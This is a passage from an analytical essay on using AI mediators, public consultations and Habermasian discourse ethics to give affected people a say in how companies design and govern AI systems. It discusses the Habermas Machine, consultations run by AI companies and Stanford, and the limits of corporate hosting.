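The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The researchers set the questions, generating them with a language model and then vetting them. No real decision depended on the answers.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most were a convenience sample from a crowdsourcing website. The exception was a "virtual citizens' assembly" of 200 people, whom a specialist non-profit organization selected to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 paper on AI and deliberation, wrongly describes the whole sample as representative.

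To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's lead over these amateur mediators was modest, and its speed is probably more useful, since it took seconds while people took several minutes.

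The system also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person changing sides would raise it by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five discussions. In 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view hadn't changed.

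Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't increase. Tessler and colleagues present this as an unmediated exchange of views, but these people couldn't reply to each other either. The comparison suggests that a good summary brings people closer to agreement than separate opinions do. It can't show that the machine works better than a conversation, because none of the groups had one. When a human mediator's statement won, opinions converged to a similar extent, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

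The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. But this weight is not enough to satisfy the universalization principle (U), because a statement can devote a third of its length to a dissenter's worry and still recommend what she rejects.

### Addressing a machine instead of each other

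In this design, which mediators call a caucus, participants never meet. This helps people who tend to be silenced in workshops. A rejected applicant could criticize letter scoring without the dean knowing she wrote the criticism, and a confident speaker couldn't interrupt her. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

However, the Habermas Machine's participants couldn't ask each other anything. The Finnish parents could answer one mother's fear of child welfare services from their own experience. The Habermas Machine might have turned that fear into a clause about "concerns regarding consequences", which people with relevant experience might not have noticed or answered.

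*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that participants' rankings can't show whether people considered opposing views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the model found wording acceptable enough to everyone. The paper calls the finding "underdetermined" rather than wrong. The objection seems fair. The critiques do give participants some chance to respond to others' views, and the groups preferred statements that took the critiques into account, but they could have done so for either reason.

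The danger of empty wording grows with the size of the group. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 article that optimizing for endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. Participants could then reach the same "fake consensus" as people who all rank privacy first but disagree about what it rules out.

In a related objection, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes, Volpe argued in 2025 that a system that optimizes for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, and that Habermas never proposed making consensus the goal of deliberation. The discourse principle (D) requires that the reasons convince people, and agreement is weaker evidence of this when a mediator pursues agreement for its own sake.

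The developers make more modest claims for the machine than its name suggests. They say that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement, and that the output should be a proposal for further discussion, not a binding policy. People who endorse "we disagree about scoring letters, for these reasons" haven't approved a rule, though their endorsement is still useful.

The system also falls short on information, because it doesn't check facts and the virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) therefore describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. Sincerity is also a problem, because the system doesn't check whether people mean what they write. Someone who learned how it responds could exaggerate an opinion to move the statement closer to her view. Tessler and colleagues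 call for research on this and ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the outcome had real consequences.

Some people may not take part if AI runs the consultation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially those sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away from a consultation about AI, the developer won't hear from the people most likely to object.

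The experiments used groups of no more than five. To reach 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people each. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which makes the process easier to check than a single large summary. But one resident's objection could be dropped in any of the three rounds of summarizing, so the organizers could keep a separate, unabridged list of unanswered objections.

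Design projects would do better to use the machine between meetings. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit its drafts before sharing them. The university could use the machine to collect private opinions from several hundred applicants, then give the draft and the list of objections to a workshop where people can question each other and the dean.

### Public input into AI models

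The Habermas Machine was an experiment in mediation, and its participants weren't deciding how any product should work. AI companies have also consulted the public about their own models.

| Consultation | Who took part | Who set the questions | Did participants exchange reasons? | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, roughly representative | The organizers, though participants could add rules | Only by voting on each other's rules | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result |
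| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | OpenAI | No, they explained their choices to the researchers | OpenAI's internal review decided what to adopt |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 people, from representative samples of the US and India | Organizers and companies | Yes, in small groups | No announced product change |

Anthropic ran the earliest of these with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. According to *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and shows where the groups agree. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains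 how the company then fine-tuned a language model to follow these principles.

This gave the public an unusually direct influence, since a model learned the rules that participants had supported. Participants could also change the agenda a little by adding rules. But someone who voted against a rule couldn't explain why to the person who had proposed it, and people outside the United States couldn't vote, though they might use the same kind of product.

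### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In 2023 the company funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in AI development. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of these teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions and suggested that alternatives might have to come from outside the technology industry.

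OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation that the company ran. Participants saw up to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

The 80% figure measures agreement between participants' preferences and one AI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, on prompts that OpenAI selected. OpenAI notes that another model might interpret the document differently. Participants never reviewed the document itself, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the public approve of it.

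Where the rankings diverged, a researcher or an AI model proposed changes to the document, and OpenAI decided through an internal review which to accept. The old text allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups, and one adopted change made clear that this means content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign (OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, 2025, a consultancy's summary). The company rejected a more popular proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass targeting. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported.

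OpenAI may well have been right about political targeting. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million personalized messages, but U requires people to consider such effects. In a discussion, OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked whether participants still wanted the change, and participants could have questioned its evidence. Instead, OpenAI weighed their stated preferences against reasons they never heard. It acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with them either.

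A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the reasons that participants had given. OpenAI published the criteria for good answers that participants had rated or written. No participant saw the criteria that others had written. For each prompt, the researchers also produced a shorter set of up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. They warn that this set often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

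One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The editors of the short version left out both criteria, which removed a disagreement the participants might have resolved. Someone who knew the region could have explained why religion matters to the economics, and the others might have accepted a factual sentence about it.

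### Stanford's forums with technology companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses Deliberative Polling, in which organizers survey a representative sample, give people balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The lab's *Understanding AI adoption* lists forums for Meta every year from 2022 to 2025. One, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants.

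In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organizations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants met on an AI-assisted online platform where, unlike in the Habermas Machine, people talk to each other. In an earlier study that Tessler and colleagues cite, participants rated discussions with the platform's automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators.

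Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language. A company can use conditional answers like these more easily than a simple yes or no.

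By Habermas's standard, this is the best of the large consultations, because people received vetted information and heard each other's reasons. It still treated them mainly as future users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists as its guiding questions how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A clinic receptionist who has to answer calls from hundreds of agents is an indirect stakeholder, and she would ask instead whether she may refuse to deal with them. A representative sample might include a few receptionists, but only by chance.

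It is also unclear whether the forum changed anything. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. Meta listed the findings in March 2026 without announcing a product change. The companies may have used the results internally, but participants can't tell. Each company could publish a reply to every main finding, saying what it will change in response or why it rejects the finding. The lab has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies.

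### Simulated stakeholders

All these methods still require people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save work for the organizers, but participants must still read, write and come back. Its remedy is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. A company could go further and ask a language model to play a dyslexic applicant or an elderly patient, without contacting any such person.

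*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested AI agents that represent individuals in discussions of AI policy. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but they had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. Skill at instructing an agent could therefore replace skill at speaking as an unfair advantage.

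In the same study, 746 people tried the process. They preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between these two alternatives, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Prabhu recommends using the agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. This is sensible, particularly for a small association that can't send someone to every meeting, as long as its members can read what the agent said and withdraw it.

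Software can predict a crowd's views more accurately than an individual's. Hitzig and colleagues used the published criteria to score new chatbot answers, which 982 people then ranked. When two answers were compared, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The crowd's combined ranking favored the higher-scoring answer about 75% of the time. The scores weren't tailored to individuals, so a model that knew a person's earlier answers might predict that person's preferences better. But an accurate prediction of the crowd can hide many errors about its members, and U concerns each member.

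The errors may also affect the same people whom consultations already miss. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. For example, scoring software could misread an applicant writing in her third language, and the simulation meant to represent her objections could misread her too.

Even if these problems disappeared and a model predicted every applicant's answer correctly, its output wouldn't be the assent that D requires, for three reasons. First, people's answers can change when they hear new arguments, so a forecast of what an applicant thinks today may not match what she would accept after a discussion. Second, even if the model could forecast that too, she wouldn't have had the chance to question the university or make it answer her. Third, she wouldn't have agreed to anything, so the university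 couldn't tell her that she had accepted the rule, just as a shop can't charge a customer for a coat merely because it correctly predicted that she would buy it.

A perfect forecast would still be evidence that applicants *could* approve the rule, but the university could confirm the forecast only by asking them. A simulated discussion also gives applicants no chance to change how they understand their own needs.

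Simulated objections are more useful than simulated consent. If a model simulating a dyslexic applicant generates the objection that the software may mistake spelling errors for a lack of interest, the university can check this even if no real applicant has raised it. The university learns very little from a simulated applicant's acceptance of the scoring. It could run such simulations before a workshop to improve its briefing and find groups it has overlooked, then invite people from those groups to say what the model got wrong.

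## Whether a company can host a fair dialogue

Even if a company found the right people, briefed them well and gave them enough time, a critic could still object to the company as host. A firm has to earn money in a market, and it sets the meeting's topic and makes the final decision. If participants persuade its managers to drop a profitable product, the owners can appoint new managers. On this view, anything the firm calls a dialogue is strategic action, because the firm will listen only as long as doing so is profitable.

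### Money and power in Habermas's social theory

Habermas made much of this argument himself. In the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he describes a "lifeworld", the background of language, culture and relationships that people rely on when they talk things over. He contrasts it with two systems, the economy and the state administration, in which money and power largely replace agreement. A customer buying a coat doesn't have to convince the shop that she deserves it, and a tax office doesn't have to persuade each taxpayer that the rate is right.

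Habermas doesn't want to abolish these systems, since a modern society couldn't feed its cities if people had to debate every delivery. He worries that money and power will spread into areas that depend on mutual understanding, such as families, schools and public debate. He calls this the colonization of the lifeworld, and a company does this on a small scale when it pays a patients' association for its approval.

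Habermas writes that people inside organizations act communicatively "only with reservation". Colleagues give each other reasons, but they know that somebody can end the discussion by pointing to the rules or the hierarchy. Thomas McCarthy, who translated the book into English, objected that Habermas makes organizations sound more mechanical than they are, since even a strict hierarchy depends on people explaining themselves and reaching informal agreements. Both seem to be right. A company's staff can argue honestly with patients, but the company can end the argument when the result becomes expensive, and the patients usually can't prevent it.

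Mingers recounts a similar dispute among operational researchers. In the 1980s Michael Jackson, a systems theorist, argued that discussion-based methods could never bring about radical change because they would always reflect the views of those in power. Three leading designers of such methods replied that nobody can know a project's outcome in advance. That is true, but it gives the weaker side little protection. A rejected applicant needs some assurance, not just the possibility, that the university will act on a good argument.

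### Companies as political actors

According to the economist Milton Friedman, a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit within the rules. This view assumes that a state sets adequate rules and that people broadly share the customs behind them. *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation* (Palazzo and Scherer, 2006) argues that neither assumption holds for companies that operate across many countries.

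Palazzo and Scherer use a distinction between three kinds of legitimacy. A company has pragmatic legitimacy if people benefit from it, cognitive legitimacy if they take it for granted, and moral legitimacy if they judge it to be right after hearing reasons. A company can lose cognitive legitimacy quickly. American companies had long moved to offshore tax havens without much protest, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people began to call the practice unpatriotic. Palazzo and Scherer conclude that companies increasingly need moral legitimacy. They have to earn it in public debate by "providing good reasons and accepting better reasons", and can't buy or engineer it.

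Palazzo and Scherer would keep market transactions as the normal way of coordinating business, with citizens stepping in only when the consequences look harmful. They borrow Habermas's image of a siege, in which citizens surround a system with arguments without trying to conquer it. However, Habermas was writing about citizens' influence on the political system, and a company doesn't have to face an election as a government does. It may only have to wait until newspapers stop covering the issue.

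*Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility* (Scherer and Palazzo, 2007), published a year later, bases its view of the firm as a political actor on Habermas's theory of democracy. In lecture slides, Scherer (2012) calls this approach "Habermas2" to distinguish it from an earlier "Habermas1" approach. The change makes the theory easier to apply, because a company no longer has to create an ideal conversation and only has to answer for itself in a public debate it doesn't control. This is a good answer to the critic for public debate, but it doesn't help with a VBE workshop, where the company controls the debate.

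Some readers of Habermas think he would reject the idea of a political company. The blog post *Habermasian Political Corporate Social Responsibility* quotes Glen Whelan, who argued in 2012 that a Habermasian view requires a fairly strict division of labour between multinational companies and states, in which companies should do no harm and states should make the rules. This view seems closer to Habermas's own theory, in which citizens control the economy mainly through democratic law.

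The disagreement matters because a company that takes over public tasks also gains power over them. In *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016) define a company's political role as providing public goods, such as health care or education, where authorities are unable or unwilling to. They also say that earlier work neglected the return of government regulation. Where a state does regulate AI, a company has less reason to substitute for it. Even if the law allowed the university in the admissions case to score letters, the university would still have to decide whether it should.

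### Deliberation about opaque systems

AI gives companies another reason to talk to outsiders. Buhmann and Fieseler's *Towards a deliberative framework for responsible innovation in artificial intelligence* starts from the problem that informed debate requires information, but AI systems are often hard to explain or trace. According to a summary by BI Norwegian Business School, their main recommendations are that developers should openly share the shortcomings of their technology and that journalists and activists can translate between experts and the public.

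The argument is strongest when the developers don't understand a system's effects either. A teacher who notices that school-leavers have started writing all their letters in the same cheerful tone knows something about the scoring software that its developers don't. The company needs her knowledge even if it cares only about accuracy. But a company that hides what it already knows, to keep an advantage or avoid a lawsuit, has no such reason to become more open.

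In later work, the two researchers divide the task among several forums. Experts examine technical questions, the wider public judges the effects, and small citizen panels or similar bodies explain each side to the other. Although the researchers support corporate deliberation, they would keep the AI industry out of these intermediate bodies wherever possible, because it has an organized interest in the outcome. They admit that companies may use dialogue to deflect criticism or delay regulation, but hope that such empty gestures are sometimes an early stage of real change. Some companies may well develop in this way, but others could keep making empty gestures for as long as these work.

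### Moral and strategic at the same time

Management scholars disagree about whether a company has to put its strategy aside. Noland and Phillips (2010), in *Stakeholder Engagement, Discourse Ethics and Strategic Management*, describe two camps. The "Habermasians" want conditions that keep power differences and strategic motives from corrupting the conversation. The "Ethical Strategists" reply that engagement has to be part of a firm's strategy, because the purpose of a firm, properly understood, is to create value for all its stakeholders. Noland and Phillips side with the Ethical Strategists.

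Spiekermann gives an example of two companies that could do well by taking people's discomfort seriously. L3 gained a competitive advantage with an airport body scanner that shows only an outline of the passenger. She once calculated that the company could earn over a billion euros if every European airport bought two. Passengers still had to raise their hands like suspects, and at least one European competitor responded with a scanner that let them keep their hands down. Spiekermann doesn't oppose profit, but she wants a "healthy" one, which keeps the company going and pays reasonable wages.

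The two camps disagree partly because they use "strategic" differently. Habermas does not object to people wanting something from a conversation. A rejected applicant attends the workshop in her own interest, and a company may host it in the hope of gaining loyal customers. Both can still argue honestly in the discussion. The company would act strategically in Habermas's sense only if it tried to get its way by means other than honest argument, such as withholding an error rate.

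Hosting a fair dialogue is hard when acting on the better argument would cost the company money. For example, a passenger who thinks that airports shouldn't scan people's bodies at all isn't a market opportunity for a company that makes scanners. The Ethical Strategists could say that ignoring her is bad strategy in the long run, but that prediction will sometimes be false. They could also define good strategy as strategy that treats her fairly, but this would make their claim true by definition and wouldn't help a manager who expects a loss this year decide what to do. A company can therefore be both moral and strategic, but its stakeholders can find out which it puts first only when the two conflict.

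### Apel on acting where discourse isn't possible

Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's colleague, wrote about people who want to settle matters by argument but can't rely on others to do the same. In *Diskurs und Verantwortung* (Discourse and Responsibility, 1988), he divides discourse ethics into two parts. Part A justifies the principle that people should resolve moral conflicts through discourse. Part B deals with how to act responsibly where the conditions for such discourse don't yet exist. Apel argues that a person who is responsible for others may not simply act as if everyone were honest, because those others would suffer if that turned out to be false.

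A start-up that sells letter-scoring software may want to publish its error rates. If its competitors hide theirs, universities may buy from those competitors instead, and the start-up's employees may lose their jobs. Apel would allow the start-up to act strategically as far as necessary, but he would also require it to help create conditions in which strategic action is no longer needed. The start-up might therefore keep some technical details secret while campaigning for a law that makes every supplier disclose its errors.

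Habermas rejected this addition. He thought Apel was building a goal into a theory that was supposed to explain what people owe each other whatever their goals are. Nobody can reasonably expect people to follow a norm that others ignore, but Habermas thought the law should deal with that problem. For the start-up, both philosophers arrive at much the same remedy, a rule that binds all competitors. Apel's account has the advantage of telling the start-up what to do until the rule exists.

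Almost any company could claim that competition forces it to be secretive. To use Apel's argument honestly, it would have to say which condition is missing, why it needs this much secrecy, and what it is doing to change the situation. A company that lobbies against a disclosure law can't use its competitors' secrecy as an excuse for its own.

The same reasoning applies to stakeholders. Activists sometimes refuse to talk to a company because they expect its power to decide the outcome, and they organize boycotts or protests instead. Palazzo and Scherer concede that such pressure may be necessary to start a debate, as it was with working conditions in clothing sweatshops, but they say it cannot produce a morally legitimate solution. On Apel's view, rejected applicants could justify a protest outside the university if it refused to meet them and they were willing to talk once it agreed.

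### Public relations and unpaid work

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and three colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a system look fairer than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. People who solve them have helped train AI systems, mostly without pay and often without knowing it, and gain no influence by doing so. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which people share power over the system.

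The review of participatory AI projects by Delgado and colleagues describes a related criticism that designers often extract people's input for goals that these people didn't set and may not share. Some scholars speak of "pseudo-participation" when participants can only choose among or evaluate options that others have prepared. In one project described in the same group's earlier interviews, a participant trained a model of their own values and preferences. For an unspecified time, the model would then vote on how to allocate resources, even if the participant's preferences changed, so one session could pass for years of participation.

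Paying participants is the right response to the complaint about work, but it doesn't address the complaint about influence, because a well-paid tester may still have no say over what she tests. A company could report separately what work participants did for it and which decisions they changed, and it should call the exercise user research if they changed none.

Companies can also ask too much of people. One interviewee called the ideal of full participation "absurd", because somebody who joined in every decision would have no time for anything else. It would be fairer to consult people less often and about questions that are still open.

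People outside a dialogue can check only what the company publishes about it, so publicity isn't a bad sign in itself. The charge that the dialogue is just public relations becomes convincing when the company advertises that it listened but leaves out what it refused.

### Conflict instead of consensus

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects rational consensus as a goal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus rests on some group's dominance and excludes somebody. If people present a consensus as the result of reason, the losers look unreasonable and find it harder to reopen the question. Mouffe wants institutions that turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for their positions but accept each other's right to do so. She calls this "agonistic pluralism", from the Greek word for a contest.

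Her warning applies to company workshops. If the university's website announced that "participants agreed on responsible scoring", readers wouldn't learn that a dyslexic applicant had given in at the end of a long afternoon. Some conflicts also have no compromise that both sides could accept. Palazzo and Scherer point out that opponents of child labour would regard any compromise with a company as a betrayal of their beliefs, and that talking can make such a conflict worse.

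Habermas's principles give the applicant more protection than Mouffe suggests. A norm isn't valid if the applicant has good reason to refuse it, and she may raise the question again next year. Mouffe also needs some common ground, because the adversaries in her theory have to share a commitment to liberty and equality. If that commitment were only the winners' view, the losers would have no reason to respect it. A contest between the applicant and the university would only confirm that the university is stronger.

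Mouffe is more helpful on procedure. A company could let dissenters publish their objections in their own words, next to the official report. Business ethicists who share her view have also proposed arbitration. An arbitrator couldn't make a rule morally valid, but she could order the university to offer every applicant a human reader. Applicants would then no longer depend on its goodwill. The university would have to accept the arbitrator's authority before the dispute began.

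### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that calls for wider participation are aimed at the wrong target. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because decisions about AI don't generally need the kind of legitimation that political rule needs.
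2. It is redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already govern much of what AI systems do.
3. Participation uses up time and money, and this creates injustices of its own.
4. It is morally short-sighted, and participants may overlook important problems.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

He would rather make existing institutions, especially public administration, more democratic.

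The first objection is stronger against theories of democracy than against discourse ethics. A shop doesn't rule its customers, but under the discourse principle (D) it still can't justify a rule about tracking them without their agreement. A public university does exercise public authority over applicants, so its admissions may well need legitimation in Himmelreich's sense.

Whether a consultation is redundant depends on the case. A data protection authority can stop an unlawful use of letters, but it has no mandate to decide what counts as motivation. The third objection is serious because people with two jobs can't attend as many workshops as pensioners can, so each new consultation gives an advantage to those with free time. This is a reason to hold fewer consultations, limit them to the decisions with the gravest effects, and pay the people who attend.

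Short-sightedness is also a real risk, because people a company invites to discuss scoring may never ask why there are so few university places. A discussion open to questions about purpose would reduce this risk, but it couldn't create more places. Himmelreich is right that to create them, people need a parliament or a ministry more than a better workshop.

### Powers that a company doesn't control

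Most of these replies work only if someone can make the company keep its promises. Spiekermann herself remarks that technology companies currently rethink their data processing only as far as they feel threatened by legal sanctions.

Works councils are the clearest example of such a power. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Under the Act, an outside expert also counts as necessary when the council has to assess the use of AI, and the employer pays. In Austria, an employer can't introduce control measures that affect human dignity without the works council's consent.

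These rights affect the talks even before the council uses them. A manager who needs the council's agreement has to give it reasons, and the council is free to refuse. The talks may still be bargaining in Habermas's sense, but on much more equal terms. However, customers and applicants have no such body.

The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment that covers other affected people as well as employees. Before using certain high-risk systems, an organization must describe how it will use the system, which groups this may affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

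The duty covers only public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public university that used AI to decide on admissions would fall under it, but a private company that used AI to choose among job applicants generally wouldn't. Developing a system doesn't by itself bring an organization under the duty. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, so organizations need to check the amended timetable.

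By Habermas's standard, the assessment has a larger gap, because the Act doesn't require organizations to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts or civil society. An explanatory recital says only that they "could" do so where appropriate. The university could complete the form without meeting an applicant. The form would still be useful to applicants who obtained it, because they could compare the harms it lists with those they expect.

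Independent facilitators and published reasons give outsiders less power than a works council has, but a company can introduce both immediately. A facilitator is more independent if the company pays her whole fee in advance and can't dismiss her without the participants' consent. If VBE's public statement of core values also included the company's answers to the main objections, readers could see which objections the company had ignored, but they couldn't make it change its mind.

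Shareholders can put more pressure on managers. *Engaging Ethically* (Goodman and Arenas, 2015) uses discourse ethics to examine investors who say they bring marginalized people's concerns into corporate decisions. Such investors can get a meeting that a rejected applicant couldn't. But their votes come from owning shares, and the people they speak for haven't authorized them to do so.

Wenzel et al. (2025) point out in *Toward Holistic Stakeholder Engagement* that stakeholders can start the engagement themselves, through democratic governance or as activists. A school students' organization could hold its own hearing on letter scoring and invite the university and the AI company to answer questions. The organization would have no product to sell. It couldn't force the company to attend, but the audience could draw conclusions from the company's absence.

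### Willingness not to invest

VBE addresses commercial pressure in its second principle, under which companies "actively consider not investing in a system if there are ethical grounds." Few consulting methods include a reason to abandon the business idea, and a Value Lead can cite this principle when a project goes wrong.

A requirement to "consider" stopping on ethical grounds is weak because a company can comply by thinking about it briefly and then carrying on. Management also decides what counts as an ethical ground, and it will tend to see fewer of them as it spends more money. By contrast, a German employer can't satisfy a works council merely by considering its objections.

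VBE's first principle is firmer, because it tells companies to abstain from partnerships and outside services that they can't access or control. Spiekermann applies it to the admissions case. The university should find out whether the AI provider would:

- work with it on the design of the algorithm
- let it help choose the training data
- jointly ensure the quality of the data
- give it control over how the system's logic changes
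- make the system's conclusions sufficiently transparent

If any of these is missing, the university should give up the partnership. Applicants could check most of these points in a contract, but they could only guess whether the university was willing to stop. But the principle protects the organization's control over its supplier, and a university with full control could still score letters in a way that applicants reject.

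Organizations do sometimes give things up voluntarily. The university seems to have dropped the scoring without any outsider forcing it to, but the telemedicine company gave up its ranking only after the doctors' associations refused to cooperate.

A company could turn its willingness into a commitment by giving others a limited right to halt a project. Before spending much money, it would agree with stakeholder representatives on the conditions for stopping, such as being unable to bring the error rate for dyslexic applicants below a certain level. A panel that neither side controls would decide whether those conditions had been met and publish its reasons. The company could then propose a different design. Investors would dislike the risk, and the panel might sometimes stop a product that would have helped people. To make that less likely, the agreement could allow halts only for serious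 harms and include a right of appeal.
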